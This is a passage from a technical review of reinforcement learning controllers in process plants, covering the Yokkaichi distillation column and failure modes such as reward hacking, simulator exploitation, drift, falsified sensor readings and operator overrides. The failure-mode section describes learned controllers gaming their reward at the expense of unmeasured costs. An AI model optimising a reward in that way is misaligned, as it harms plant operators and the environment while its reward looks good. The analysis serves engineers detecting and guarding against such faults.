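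The 21% saving applies only to the cooling units in the server rooms. In the first room these used about 25 kilowatts, compared with 550 for the servers, so the saving is around 5 kilowatts, or 1% of the servers' consumption. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which could shift some of the cooling load to the chillers that cool the water. Pump speed and water temperature hardly changed, which suggests this effect was small, but the study does not report the chillers' electricity use.

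Other live tests have found savings of a similar size. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Google's earlier and better-known figure of 40% drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

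Zhan, Zhu and colleagues could not try rival methods in the working data centre, so they built a small test room with 22 servers. Each method controlled the room's cooling unit for six hours at each of three loads. Two of the alternatives saved energy by letting the air get too hot. One was a DDPG-based controller trained only on the records, and the other was a standard offline method called conservative Q-learning. The new method kept the air within the temperature limit throughout. Good results from one offline method are therefore weak evidence that another is safe, even with the same data.

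The new method has no hard safety guarantee either, since its temperature limits are penalties in the reward. Its developers acknowledge that these penalties may not be enough under unusual conditions and that they tested the method at only one commercial site. A server room is also easier to control than a boiler, because dozens of sensors directly measure the main danger, overheating, and the controller chooses 22 settings instead of about 100.

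## A butadiene distillation column run by reinforcement learning since 2022

Unlike the data-centre policy, which learned from records, the policy at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, learned on a simulator. Since 2022 it has set two valves on a working distillation column. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when the ENEOS group took over the business, which became ENEOS Materials. The controller comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese manufacturer of control systems.

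### Two valves, three goals

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Heat at the bottom boils part of the liquid, and the rising vapour becomes richer in the components that boil most easily. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as some of the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so small disturbances can spoil the separation. The Yokkaichi column is heated by both steam and waste heat. Making steam uses fuel, so the operators want to use as much waste heat as they can.

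The plant also has to keep the liquid level in the column steady. The level rises when more liquid flows in than boils off or drains away, and it keeps rising until somebody corrects the imbalance. If the bottom of a column holds as much liquid as flows through it in ten minutes, an inflow 2% greater than the outflow increases the amount of liquid by 3% in a quarter of an hour. Rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly cooling the air around the column.

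Operators dealt with this by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. In an interview for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the production team said they had tried and failed to automate the valves with both the distributed control system (DCS) and advanced process control, which usually means a form of MPC.

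Waste heat usually varies with the process that produces it, while steam is available on demand. So a busy operator has a reason to use more steam than necessary, similar to how blast furnace operators keep some heat in reserve.

### Keeping each policy close to the last

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), in 2018. Its foundation is a method from *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010), which charges the learner for departing from its previous policy. *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022) uses the same method for robots. In the notation used so far, the value of a state is

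V(s) = max over π of Σₐ π(a|s)·[Q(s, a) − (1/η)·log(π(a|s)/π̄(a|s))]

where π̄ is the previous policy, Q(s, a) is the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and η sets how fast the policy may change. The policy that achieves this maximum has probabilities proportional to

π̄(a|s)·exp(η·Q(s, a))

Suppose the old policy is equally likely to open a valve slightly or leave it alone. The learner now estimates that opening it is worth 1 more than leaving it alone, and η is 0.5. The probability of opening rises to 62%, whereas the greedy policy in ordinary Q-learning would open the valve every time. If the next round gives the opposite estimate, the probability returns to 50%. Random errors therefore partly cancel over many rounds, but an error that recurs in every round, such as a mistake in the simulator, does not.

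In practice the algorithm stores a preference Ψ for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities proportional to exp(η·Ψ). Each round changes them by

Ψ(s, a) ← Ψ(s, a) + r + γ·M(s′) − M(s)

where M is the average preference in a state, weighted by the policy's current probabilities. An action gains preference if its reward and the state it leads to are together better than the present average. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state at this point, and an average is less sensitive to a single overrated action.

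### What the kernel and the factoring do

The learner uses a kernel to measure how similar two states are, because a table of preferences would be useless for a column whose temperatures and levels vary continuously. With a common choice of kernel, the preference for an action is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, as in the incinerator's radial basis function network, with one function centred on each state from earlier trials. A trial with the level at 52% therefore also changes the learner's preferences at 53%.

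Comparing every stored state with every other becomes computationally demanding, since 10,000 states make 100 million pairs. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) presents a variant that uses an approximation called Fast-food. It converts each state into a fixed number of random features whose products approximate the kernel, so the number of weights no longer grows with the number of trials.

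"Factorial" refers to the actions. Like Pan and Wang's scheduling network, the algorithm scores each part of a decision separately, so ten valves with five possible moves each need 50 scores instead of almost 10 million. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) explains that this removes the exponential growth that would otherwise make plant-wide control impractical. The Yokkaichi column hardly needed the factoring because it has only two valves. The disadvantage is that separate scores can't represent a rule such as "open either valve, but not both". Both choices can still depend on the same measurements, so the algorithm can adjust one valve at the next step in response to the effects of the other.

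Zhu and colleagues tested their variant on a commercial simulator of a whole plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. Without a model of the process, it learned a stable policy that raised production. It performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller, so their own test does not show a clear advantage over MPC.

Yokogawa says in its *AI Control Learning Service* that FKDPP needs fewer trials than general reinforcement learning. This is plausible because each trial informs the learner about similar states, there are fewer actions to try, and one misleading batch can't overturn the policy. But the number of trials in one training run doesn't include the runs engineers need to find good values for settings such as η and the kernel width. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* says this tuning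 takes up a large part of the time needed to get reinforcement learning to work, and proposes more cautious updates that still improve the policy when the settings are poor.

### From the simulator to six months of advice

| Stage | Time | Who moved the valves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator training and engineering review | From August 2020 | Operators |
| Advisory mode | Six months, before January 2022 | Operators, entering the settings they accepted |
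| First closed-loop test | 17 January to 21 February 2022 | Policy |
| Longer field test | April 2022 to March 2023 | Policy |
| Routine use | Since March 2023 | Policy |

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised the work. The project's leaders at Yokogawa and JSR already knew each other from the committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines on AI reliability in plants.

The engineers first built a model of the column in OmegaLand, a simulator from a Yokogawa subsidiary. Yokogawa (2022) says the model was based on the plant's design information, while Control Global writes that the team used actual plant data. Both accounts may be right, because engineers often adjust a model based on design information to fit measurements.

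The policy then learned on the simulator. Takamitsu Matsubara, who helped develop FKDPP at the Nara Institute, calls the reward function the key to reinforcement learning and credits the stable operation to the process knowledge built into it. The companies' announcements do not give the formula, so engineers at other plants cannot tell how it weighs steam against the liquid level or whether it has a separate term for purity.

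Next, engineers checked the policy against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. They also ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training. As at the Raahe steelworks, the past data did not include the results of moves that only the policy would have made.

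The six months in advisory mode helped to fill that gap. Operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the valve settings they accepted into the DCS. This was manageable by hand because there were only two settings every 15 minutes, compared with dozens of boiler settings for DeepThermal. Six months was also long enough to cover a range of weather and feedstock. The trial was therefore much closer to closed-loop operation than DeepThermal's tests of about an hour. However, if operators rejected the strangest recommendations, the trial did not test the ones they knew least about.

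### Closed-loop operation

From 17 January 2022, the policy set the valves itself for 35 days, or 840 hours. At their usual pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustment in that time. Control Global reports that operators never took over manually and that no product was off-specification. It rained and snowed during the run, and customers received the butadiene.

A member of the production team recalls several phone calls during those weeks from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run was continuous, so evidently nobody stopped it. This is good evidence about how the column ran, but poor evidence of how comfortable the operators were. According to the team, the operators later became comfortable with the AI and learned from some of its moves.

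The plant then shut down for scheduled maintenance, and the policy resumed control of the column in April. Over the following year it handled seasonal temperature differences of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feed. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced that the plant had formally adopted the policy (Yokogawa, 2023).

The companies also claimed that the same control model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during the shutdown. In the later interview feature, however, Yokogawa describes the model that started in April 2022 as a new, more stable version, revised using data from the first test. The year of operation after the shutdown therefore can't show that the original model needed no changes, though the revision may have been small, or the original might have worked too.

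According to Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials, by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years, through further shutdowns, without problems related to the model. The current model holds the level within 5% of its target. The team wants to get within about 2% and has been developing another model, with the existing one as a fallback. It also wants to use the method in the plant's polymerisation process, which it expects to be harder.

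### Limits, interlocks and the off switch

Rule-based limits constrain the policy's commands. Control Global does not list them, but a typical limit keeps a valve between two positions or caps how far it can move in one step. The existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and before closing the loop, the companies planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Operators can switch the AI off and return to normal DCS operation.

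The limits and interlocks are unlikely to respond to a policy that wastes a little steam every hour, because every command and measurement may be within its permitted range. Operators or engineers have to notice the waste from the trends.

When the AI is switched off, operators must adjust the two valves by hand, because the DCS could not automate them. They may have to do this during a storm, but they no longer practise it every 15 minutes, and newer staff may never have done it for a whole shift. Regular periods of manual operation would maintain the skill but would use some extra steam. The off switch also works best if the operator on shift feels free to use it without phoning a manager first.

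### What the 40% covers

The best-known result from Yokkaichi is a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, with the corresponding emissions. The 40% therefore does not apply to the whole plant's energy use, and it may not apply to all the steam used by the column. For example, if maintaining the level took a quarter of the column's steam, the column's total steam use would fall by 10%.

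The percentage also depends on how much steam the operators were using, so a modest improvement in heat recovery can produce a large percentage cut in steam. If steam supplied 20 units of heat and waste heat supplied 80, cutting steam by 40% would save 8 units, and the column would need only 10% more waste heat to replace them. If each source had supplied 50 units, the same cut would require 40% more waste heat. The financial value depends on the tonnes of steam saved, which the announcement does not give.

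Its text does not specify which period of manual operation was the baseline, or whether the companies adjusted for weather, feed and production rate. The announcement after the first 35 days mentioned energy savings but gave no percentage. The 40% figure appeared a year later, after the maintenance shutdown. Cleaning or repairing heat exchangers can improve heat recovery, so comparing energy use before and after the shutdown could attribute some of that improvement to the policy. Alternating between manual and AI control would separate the effect of the policy from that of the maintenance.

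How to interpret the steam saving also depends on how tightly the operators held the level. A controller that lets the level drift within 5% can store extra liquid while waste heat is short and boil it off later without using steam. If the operators aimed for a narrower range, part of the saving came from relaxing the target, but if they allowed a wider one, the policy saved steam while meeting a stricter target.

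Even a carefully measured saving over manual control would not show that reinforcement learning was necessary. Any automatic controller that coordinated both valves around the clock might save much of the same steam. The failed attempts with conventional control are evidence against this, but the team does not say which models those attempts used or how much work went into them. The reinforcement learning project lasted 18 months and had a purpose-built simulator, weekly meetings and almost daily attention to the data. A fair comparison would give model predictive control (MPC) the same simulator and effort. Yokogawa says that advanced process control struggles with rapid vaporisation and large changes in composition. MPC with a simple linear model does have this weakness, but 15 minutes between adjustments is plenty of time to solve a nonlinear model.

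Sakura said ENEOS Materials deliberately looked for a task that still needed frequent manual work and left alone the loops where PID and advanced process control did well. The company does not claim that its controller is better than well-functioning conventional control.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Yokogawa, its customer and Matsubara, who helped develop the algorithm. Control Global's article appeared in conference coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. Yokogawa bases its claim that the 2022 test was a world first on its own survey, and the claim covers only AI that directly changes a manipulated variable in a chemical plant. This excludes the actor-critic controller on the Hamburg waste kiln, which changed a setpoint. FKDPP won a Vaaler Award in 2025. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* lists the criteria as significance, novelty and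 breadth of application, which do not include checking the plant's steam measurements.

Still, a customer has kept the controller on a production column for over four years, with its own product at risk and an easy way to turn the controller off. This is strong evidence that the controller works reliably enough to be worth keeping, though the 40% figure is much less certain.

### A standard function in CENTUM

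In the first test, the policy reached Yokogawa's CENTUM VP control system through a separate software interface. In February 2023 the company began selling FKDPP as a service for edge controllers, which are small computers installed near the equipment. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), dated 17 November, announces that CENTUM R7.02 has AI functions built in as standard and goes on sale on 19 November. Their English names, from the title in Yokogawa's *Recent News*, are AI Control and AI Estimation.

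*L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary from Le Fil IA, describes AI Control as a block in the field control station that runs a policy trained with FKDPP. The same station runs the PID loops, and operators monitor AI Control from their usual screens. AI Estimation, a soft sensor for quantities such as concentration, runs on a separate station.

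The policy runs in the field control station, which is not part of the safety system. Yokogawa's CENTUM VP brochure shows the safety control station as a separate unit that detects abnormal conditions and serves as the last line of defence.

Including the software as standard removes some of the integration work, and according to Le Fil IA, more than 30,000 CENTUM systems have been delivered since 1975. But a plant still needs a simulator of its own process, a suitable reward and people to review the policy. This work took most of the 18 months at Yokkaichi. A customer could now skip the long advisory period more easily, since the policy is already connected to the valves.

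The other plant known to use FKDPP is Aramco's much larger Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated policies control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. In such a unit, a liquid called amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and steam then heats the amine to drive them out. Circulating more amine cleans the gas better but takes more steam and pumping power. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* reports that the policies were trained and evaluated on a simulator, then introduced section by section in three phases. They work through CENTUM VP and rely on the plant's existing safety functions.

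According to Le Fil IA, early measurements at Fadhili indicate 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, with a detailed evaluation still to come. These savings may represent far more energy than Yokkaichi's 40%, because that figure covers only the steam that kept one column's liquid level steady.

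## How learned controllers go wrong in a plant

The operators at Yokkaichi would soon notice if the column's liquid level went out of control. Many failures of learned controllers are harder to notice, because the reward keeps rising while something it doesn't measure gets worse.

### Rewards that leave something out

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term reward hacking for exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of doing the intended task. In a plant, the loophole can be a cost that the reward leaves out. Suppose the reward for a steel converter counts the cost of reheating but not the wear of the brick lining. A lining costs 3 million yuan and lasts 5,000 heats (batches of steel), which is 600 yuan per heat. Finishing every heat at a higher temperature saves 300 yuan of reheating but shortens the lining's life to 3,000 heats, which raises its cost to 1,000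 yuan per heat. The reward improves by 300 yuan per heat while the steelworks loses 100. At 30 heats a day, the controller would seem to be saving money for the 100 days until the lining wore out.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal control towards sustainable wastewater treatment plants based on multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured a trade-off of this kind in a simulated treatment plant for about 10,000 people. Two policies, trained with a form of DDPG, set the oxygen level in the tanks and the dose of a chemical that removes phosphorus. One version of the reward counted operating cost, with a penalty for breaking the discharge limits. Compared with fixed settings, the policies saved 1,328 yuan and 1,376 kilowatt-hours over ten simulated days by lowering average oxygen from 1.5 to 0.9 milligrams per litre and the chemical dose by 36%. The treated water carried more nutrients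 that feed algae, equivalent to an extra 4 kilograms of phosphate.

The fixed settings had kept phosphorus at about 0.4 milligrams per litre, below the limit of 0.5, so the policies could let it rise somewhat without a penalty. Adding a nutrient term to the reward helped only partly. With a weight of 0.26 on that term, alongside terms for energy and greenhouse gases, the discharge still rose by 2 kilograms, presumably because gains on the other two terms outweighed the increase.

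The reward may also omit a quantity that the plant does not measure. Bacteria in treatment tanks give off nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, in amounts that depend on the oxygen supply. *The trade-off between N2O emission and energy saving through aeration control* (2022), a simulation study, compares low aeration with very low aeration. It projects that by 2050, when electricity is cleaner, very low aeration will cause 3.6 to 4.2% more total greenhouse gas emissions, despite saving energy. A reward based on metered electricity use would still favour very low aeration.

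Leaving an objective out of the reward can have obvious effects. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the standard reward of the Industrial Benchmark counts only consumption and wear, which encourages the controller to do nothing, while a reward that counts only the error encourages it to swing between extremes. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for the chilled-water valves that cool a hotel. If the controller is rewarded for using less energy than a target, it can earn that reward by closing the valve while the rooms heat up. Their reward therefore penalises energy use above the target and gives no bonus for use below it.

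To detect reward hacking, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises logging the real measures of success separately from the reward. For the converter, these would include lining thickness, and the warning sign would be a reward that rises while the lining thins faster than usual. The method fails for quantities that are measured too rarely, such as dioxins.

### Policies that exploit errors in the simulator

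A policy that learns in a simulator tends to favour situations where the simulator predicts better results than the plant would give, as the searches for blast furnace settings do. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020) add in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* that errors in a learned model can accumulate from step to step. Suppose a model overstates how much a wide-open valve cools a reactor by half a degree per step. After 20 steps, the simulated reactor is 10 degrees cooler than the real one would be, and a policy rewarded for low temperature learns to open the valve wide.

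In the hotel study, Ali and colleagues found that their simulator could get the effect of the valve backwards. It modeled each cooling unit by looking up the seven most similar moments in the records. On some units, it linked open valves with hot rooms, reversing cause and effect, as with coke in blast furnaces. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened, although in the raw data the two rose together, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.97. A policy trained on those units could have learned that opening the valve saves energy.

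Forcing the effect to have the right sign corrected this and cut the error in predicted energy over six hours to about a sixth of its previous value. The team later gave up the simulator and trained on recorded transitions. Neither version affected guests, because both ran only in shadow mode, in which the software computes commands but does not send them to the valves.

Engineers can catch such errors before training by changing one action at a time in the simulator and checking that the response has the right sign and a plausible size. They can also check the critic's estimates, which fell to −34,000 in one of the hotel runs. With a discount factor of 0.98, the return cannot exceed 50 times the largest single reward, so −34,000 would require an average penalty of 680 per step, whereas the comfort penalty in that reward never exceeds 1.

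A common check is to train several models and distrust predictions that differ widely between them. Like DeepThermal's penalties, this check misses the hotel's problem, because models trained on the same misleading records can all make the same wrong prediction.

Errors in a physical simulator can also cause a controller to fail. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a controller trained on an accurate model tolerated disturbances and small mismatches, while one trained on a poor model did well in simulation but failed in physical experiments.

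### An offline-trained policy on a tokamak

A controller that learns from historical data still faces differences between the records and the live process. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) measured these differences on real hardware in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion research. It is much faster than a furnace but, like a furnace, has coupled controls, incomplete measurements and no accurate simulator.

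The task was to control how fast the plasma rotates at 33 points between its centre and its edge. Every 20 milliseconds, the policy set the power and torque of particle beams, the gas supply and the microwave heating. The team trained 25 neural-network models on about 18,000 past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, each lasting about four seconds. They then used PPO to train the policy inside these models, choosing one at random for each simulated run so that the policy had to work in all of them.

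In a simulated comparison, PPO had a root-mean-square error of 29.5, against 36.5 for a method that imitated past actions. Nine of the twelve reinforcement learning methods did worse than imitation, and the worst had an error of 91.4. PPO's lead may be partly an artefact of the test, which used the same 25 models that PPO had trained on.

On the real tokamak, the policy responded sensibly when the rotation target fell, reducing the torque slightly and injecting more gas. The rotation slowed but stayed consistently offset from the target. After a later change of target, the rotation near the centre jumped for reasons the team could not identify, then moved back, though not because of anything the policy did.

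The policy tracked its targets well in simulation. Sonker and colleagues attribute the difference between simulation and the live session mainly to the measurements. The models were trained on smooth profiles that software calculates after an experiment, whereas the live policy received noisy real-time estimates. Adding noise to its inputs during training did not prepare it well enough. The models also left out actuator delays, and some of the microwave and beam equipment malfunctioned during the session.

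A PI controller keeps adjusting its output as long as an offset remains. The policy received the current error but not its accumulated sum. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure tracking without an offset. This fault is easy to detect because the average error stays away from zero.

In one plasma experiment, a policy trained offline on thousands of experiments from the same machine made coordinated, physically sensible moves but still missed its target. This single result is weak evidence of how often offline training works.

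### New feedstock and ageing equipment

The tokamak's records span more than a decade, and upgrades changed the machine so much that old commands no longer reproduce old experiments. Industrial plants change in similar ways when the ore is different, the waste is wetter or deposits build up in a boiler. These changes cause distribution shift. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the policy may then encounter combinations of states and actions that are poorly represented in its data.

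Each reading can be normal even when the combination is new. Suppose a reactor's cooling valve was 80% open in the training data only when the reaction was producing a lot of heat. Deposits now block some of the heat transfer, so the valve is 80% open during ordinary production. A policy that learned to associate this valve position with a violent reaction might cut the feed unnecessarily. An alarm on the valve position or the temperature would not go off, because both are within their usual ranges.

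The hotel study reports drift in a model that predicts the building's energy use, not in the policy. In December 2025, the hotel used 26% more energy than a year earlier for the same peak heat and moisture in the air. The model's bias averaged 7.85% over a 43-day test, above the permitted 5%. In another test period, retraining the model on a longer history cut the error in total energy from 6.05% to 1.38%.

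The policy had trouble with a type of room unit it had not been trained on. Its commands jumped between extremes, and the fan was off in 23% of the readings, although the fans were always on in the historical data.

Drift is easiest to detect with a model that predicts the next measurement. If the model's errors grow and keep the same sign for days, the process has probably changed. Engineers should find the cause before they retrain, because a drifting sensor produces the same pattern, and in that case retraining would teach the policy to rely on false readings.

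### Faulty and falsified readings

If air leaks into the sampling line of an incinerator's oxygen sensor, the sensor can read 8% when the flue gas contains 6%. A learned policy will then cut the air supply, and carbon monoxide will rise. A PID controller would do the same, but engineers know which valve it will move. A policy with a hundred inputs may respond to one bad reading by moving several valves in ways nobody predicted.

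If the policy is still learning, a faulty sensor can also corrupt its reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this on a simulated walking robot. Whenever the robot moved fast enough and hit the ground with a force above 400, a simulated sensor fault added ten times the force to its reward. An actor-critic learner that received this bonus did worse on the true measure of performance than one trained without it. A sensor fault in a plant could create the same incentive. If soot blocks a gas analyser and its reading falls to zero, the policy receives its best emissions score for a sooty fire.

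Ali and colleagues limited how much bad readings can affect a model that forecasts temperatures and updates itself every five minutes. The software rejects impossible values and caps the size of each update, so one bad reading, however wrong, can change each weight only slightly. After three recorded temperature spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C, the forecasts settled within one to nine updates.

The cap works less well against persistent errors. A sensor that drifts slowly stays within the permitted range and can push the model in the same direction 288 times a day. An attacker would probably falsify the readings slowly too, since a sudden jump is easier to notice. Comparing physically related measurements can expose both problems. For example, over a few hours, the water entering a boiler should roughly equal the steam and waste water leaving it. But an attacker who controls all three readings can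 make them balance, so at least one of the sensors should be on a separate network.

### Delays and oscillation

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, explains that delays break this assumption, because the next state also depends on earlier actions that have not yet taken effect. A policy that does not receive those actions as input can overshoot, as an aggressively tuned PID controller does.

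Adding recent actions to the state helps, but it can require many extra inputs. With a ten-minute delay, a decision every 30 seconds and five manipulated variables, the policy needs 100 extra inputs, which slows learning.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, Wafi (2026) trained a DDPG policy on a simulated process with no delay. He then tested it without compensation, adding delays of 5 to 300 seconds and a valve that sticks until the command has changed enough to overcome friction. The process takes about 156 seconds to complete roughly two-thirds of its response. The policy worked with delays of up to about 20 seconds and deteriorated beyond that. Conventional controllers, including PID, also got worse, and their responses diverged at 300 seconds, so the weakness is not specific to learning. When Wafi changed the process to one that is unstable without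 control, the policy performed worse even with a delay of 10 seconds.

He then added a Smith predictor, a device from the 1950s that gives the controller

feedback = measured output − model output with delay + model output without delay

If the model is perfect, the first two terms cancel, and the policy receives undelayed output, as it did in training. This greatly reduced the effect of the delay in the tests shown, but it requires a good estimate of the delay. Wafi's stability results for a wrong estimate apply to linear controllers, not directly to the neural network.

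Learned policies can oscillate even when the control loop has no delay. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, found that jerky control actions can waste power and wear out equipment. Training a drone's controller to act more smoothly cut the drone's power consumption by almost 80%.

Training also involves chance, so retraining a plant's controller with the same method can replace a good policy with a bad one. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained each of three algorithms 50 times on the Industrial Benchmark. With DDPG and its successor TD3, some runs solved the task and others got stuck. One failed TD3 run drove the output to 100 when the target was 70.

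Engineers can detect oscillation early by adding up how far each valve travels in a day. A valve that moves by 2% of its range every minute travels the equivalent of almost 29 full strokes a day, even if the process variable looks steady on the operator's screen.

### Several learned controllers in one plant

Two controllers that work well in separate tests can fail when they run together. Suppose one policy responds to a steam shortfall by adding air and another by adding fuel, and each corrects 110% of the error at every step. Alone, either would turn a shortfall of 10 into −1 and then 0.1. Together they correct 220%, so the error grows at each step, from 10 to −12, then 14.4, then −17.3.

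Learning makes this harder because, for each policy, the others are part of the plant. Retraining one policy changes the plant that the others learned to control. Chen and colleagues dealt with this during training by giving each policy's critic the observations and actions of both policies, while each policy still acted on its own observations.

Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025), in *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, compared divided and central control in a simulated recycling plant. The plant had two control tasks, choosing between two sorting modes and deciding when to press the contents of five containers into bales. They trained a separate PPO policy for each task, and also a single policy that chose among all 22 combinations of actions.

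Every learned controller ended with a negative score when it could choose impossible actions, and the two separate policies did better than the single one. Excluding those actions improved all of them greatly and put the single policy slightly ahead. A simple controller that followed fixed rules beat them all in both cases. It chose the sorting mode that suited the most common material and pressed the fullest container whenever a press was free.

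Maus and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed rules may suit this simulation unusually well and that the training was short (100,000 steps). They also trained the sorting policy first and kept it fixed while the pressing policy learned, so the two never had to adapt to each other at the same time. The benchmark therefore provides useful evidence about excluding impossible actions but little about plants with many learners.

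Engineers can check for interaction between controllers on a real plant by holding one controller's output constant. If the swings stop, the controllers were probably reinforcing each other's corrections.

### Operators and unusual moves

A policy is most valuable when it does something operators would not have done, but such actions are hard to tell from mistakes, which also look unusual. The nervous phone calls during the first weeks at Yokkaichi reflect this difficulty.

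Suppose 10 out of 1,000 unusual moves are bad. An operator recognises 80% of the bad ones but also mistakes 10% of the good ones for bad. The operator overrides 107 moves, of which 99 are fine. After a few months, many operators would stop intervening, even in the eight cases where they were right to.

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out that people still operate or supervise most chemical processes and benefit from a strategy they can interpret. It uses reinforcement learning to improve conventional operating recipes, so the result keeps a form process engineers already know.

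To judge unusual commands, Ali and colleagues take the cases in which the policy's valve position differs from the existing controller's by at least 5 percentage points. They then calculate the share of these cases in which the difference is in the physically right direction, such as a wider opening in a room that is too warm. A low share is a clear warning. However, some good moves start in the apparently wrong direction, such as letting a furnace cool a little before a load of very dry waste, and the measure would count these as errors.

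Operators also need to know which controller is controlling the equipment. In tests before the hotel system went into use, 78 of 104 units showed the status "active" although the software was withholding their commands. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because an operator might adjust a valve by hand without knowing that a policy was also moving it.

The operators at Yokkaichi have also lost most of their manual practice. They used to make about 35,000 rounds of adjustment a year. If the policy were off for three days a year, they would make fewer than 300, divided among all the shifts. A plant can measure the loss of skill by periodically having operators run the process by hand on a simulator and comparing their results with earlier ones.

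### Accidents and near misses

It is hard to tell from published work whether a reinforcement learning controller has ever caused an accident in a process plant. ENEOS Materials reports more than four years at Yokkaichi without problems related to the model, and the data-centre policy's developers observed no violations of its limits.

These records are too short to be strong evidence of safety. If accidents happen at random and none occurs in n years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per year, at 95% confidence. For four years, that is 0.75 per year, or one accident every 16 months. Serious accidents at a chemical plant must be far rarer than that. Advisory trials add little evidence, and there are few other closed-loop deployments because, according to Maus and colleagues, reinforcement learning rarely reaches production-grade performance in real plants.

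There is also little public reporting. The companies that build or use these controllers write most of the accounts, and they have little reason to publish near misses. Some near misses may go unrecognised. When an interlock stops a furnace, for example, the log may record only a high temperature, even if a policy had been cutting the cooling for an hour. Investigators can trace the cause only if the plant stores the policy's version, inputs and commands along with the alarm.

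## Safeguards that limit what a learned controller can do

A faulty policy is dangerous only if its commands reach the equipment. Engineers can inspect the policy before use, restrict its commands, replace unsafe ones or take control away from it. The table lists these safeguards from most to least reliant on the policy behaving well.

| Safeguard | Assumption behind it | If the process model is wrong | If a sensor is wrong |
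| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspecting the policy | It will behave in operation as it did in the cases inspected | The policy may have learned a wrong response that nobody tested | The policy may react in ways nobody tested |
| Limiting the size and rate of moves | Every permitted combination of commands is safe | The limits still hold but may be too wide | The limits still hold |
| Letting the policy only correct a PID controller | The PID loop is stable by itself, and the correction has a cap | The PID constants may no longer suit the process | The PID controller follows the false reading too |
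| Building the policy on MPC | The model's error is small | Moves that look safe can break a limit | Plans start from a false state |
| Safety filter | The model's error stays within a stated margin | Unsafe commands can pass | Unsafe commands can pass |
| Switching to a conventional controller | The switch comes early enough for that controller to recover | The switch may come too late | The switch may never come |
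| Using learning only to find settings | The settings suit the real plant | The settings may be poor or unsafe | The conventional controller follows the false reading |

### Inspecting a policy with explanation methods

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a policy to run three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air. The policy received the air pressure, a forecast of demand and the compressors' current output levels. It learned with PPO in a simulator based on two weeks of factory measurements. In a simulation of one day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller had, because it kept the pressure lower on average. The pressure also stayed below the upper limit of 8 bar.

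Only penalties in the reward kept the policy within its limits. The printed reward formula subtracts the energy cost, a penalty for pressure above a reference value and a penalty for switching a compressor too often. A policy that maximised this reward exactly would turn everything off, because the formula has no penalty for low pressure. The trained policy did raise output when pressure fell, so the training code presumably contains a term that the formula omits.

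Bezold and colleagues inspected the policy in three ways:

1. They held the pressure at five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand step by step, and plotted the policy's commands.
2. They measured how strongly the output π reacts to a small change in each input sⱼ, averaged over 800 random states: Gⱼ = average of |∂π/∂sⱼ|.
3. They used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides the difference between one output and a typical output among the inputs. An input's share is its average effect when the inputs are added in every possible order.

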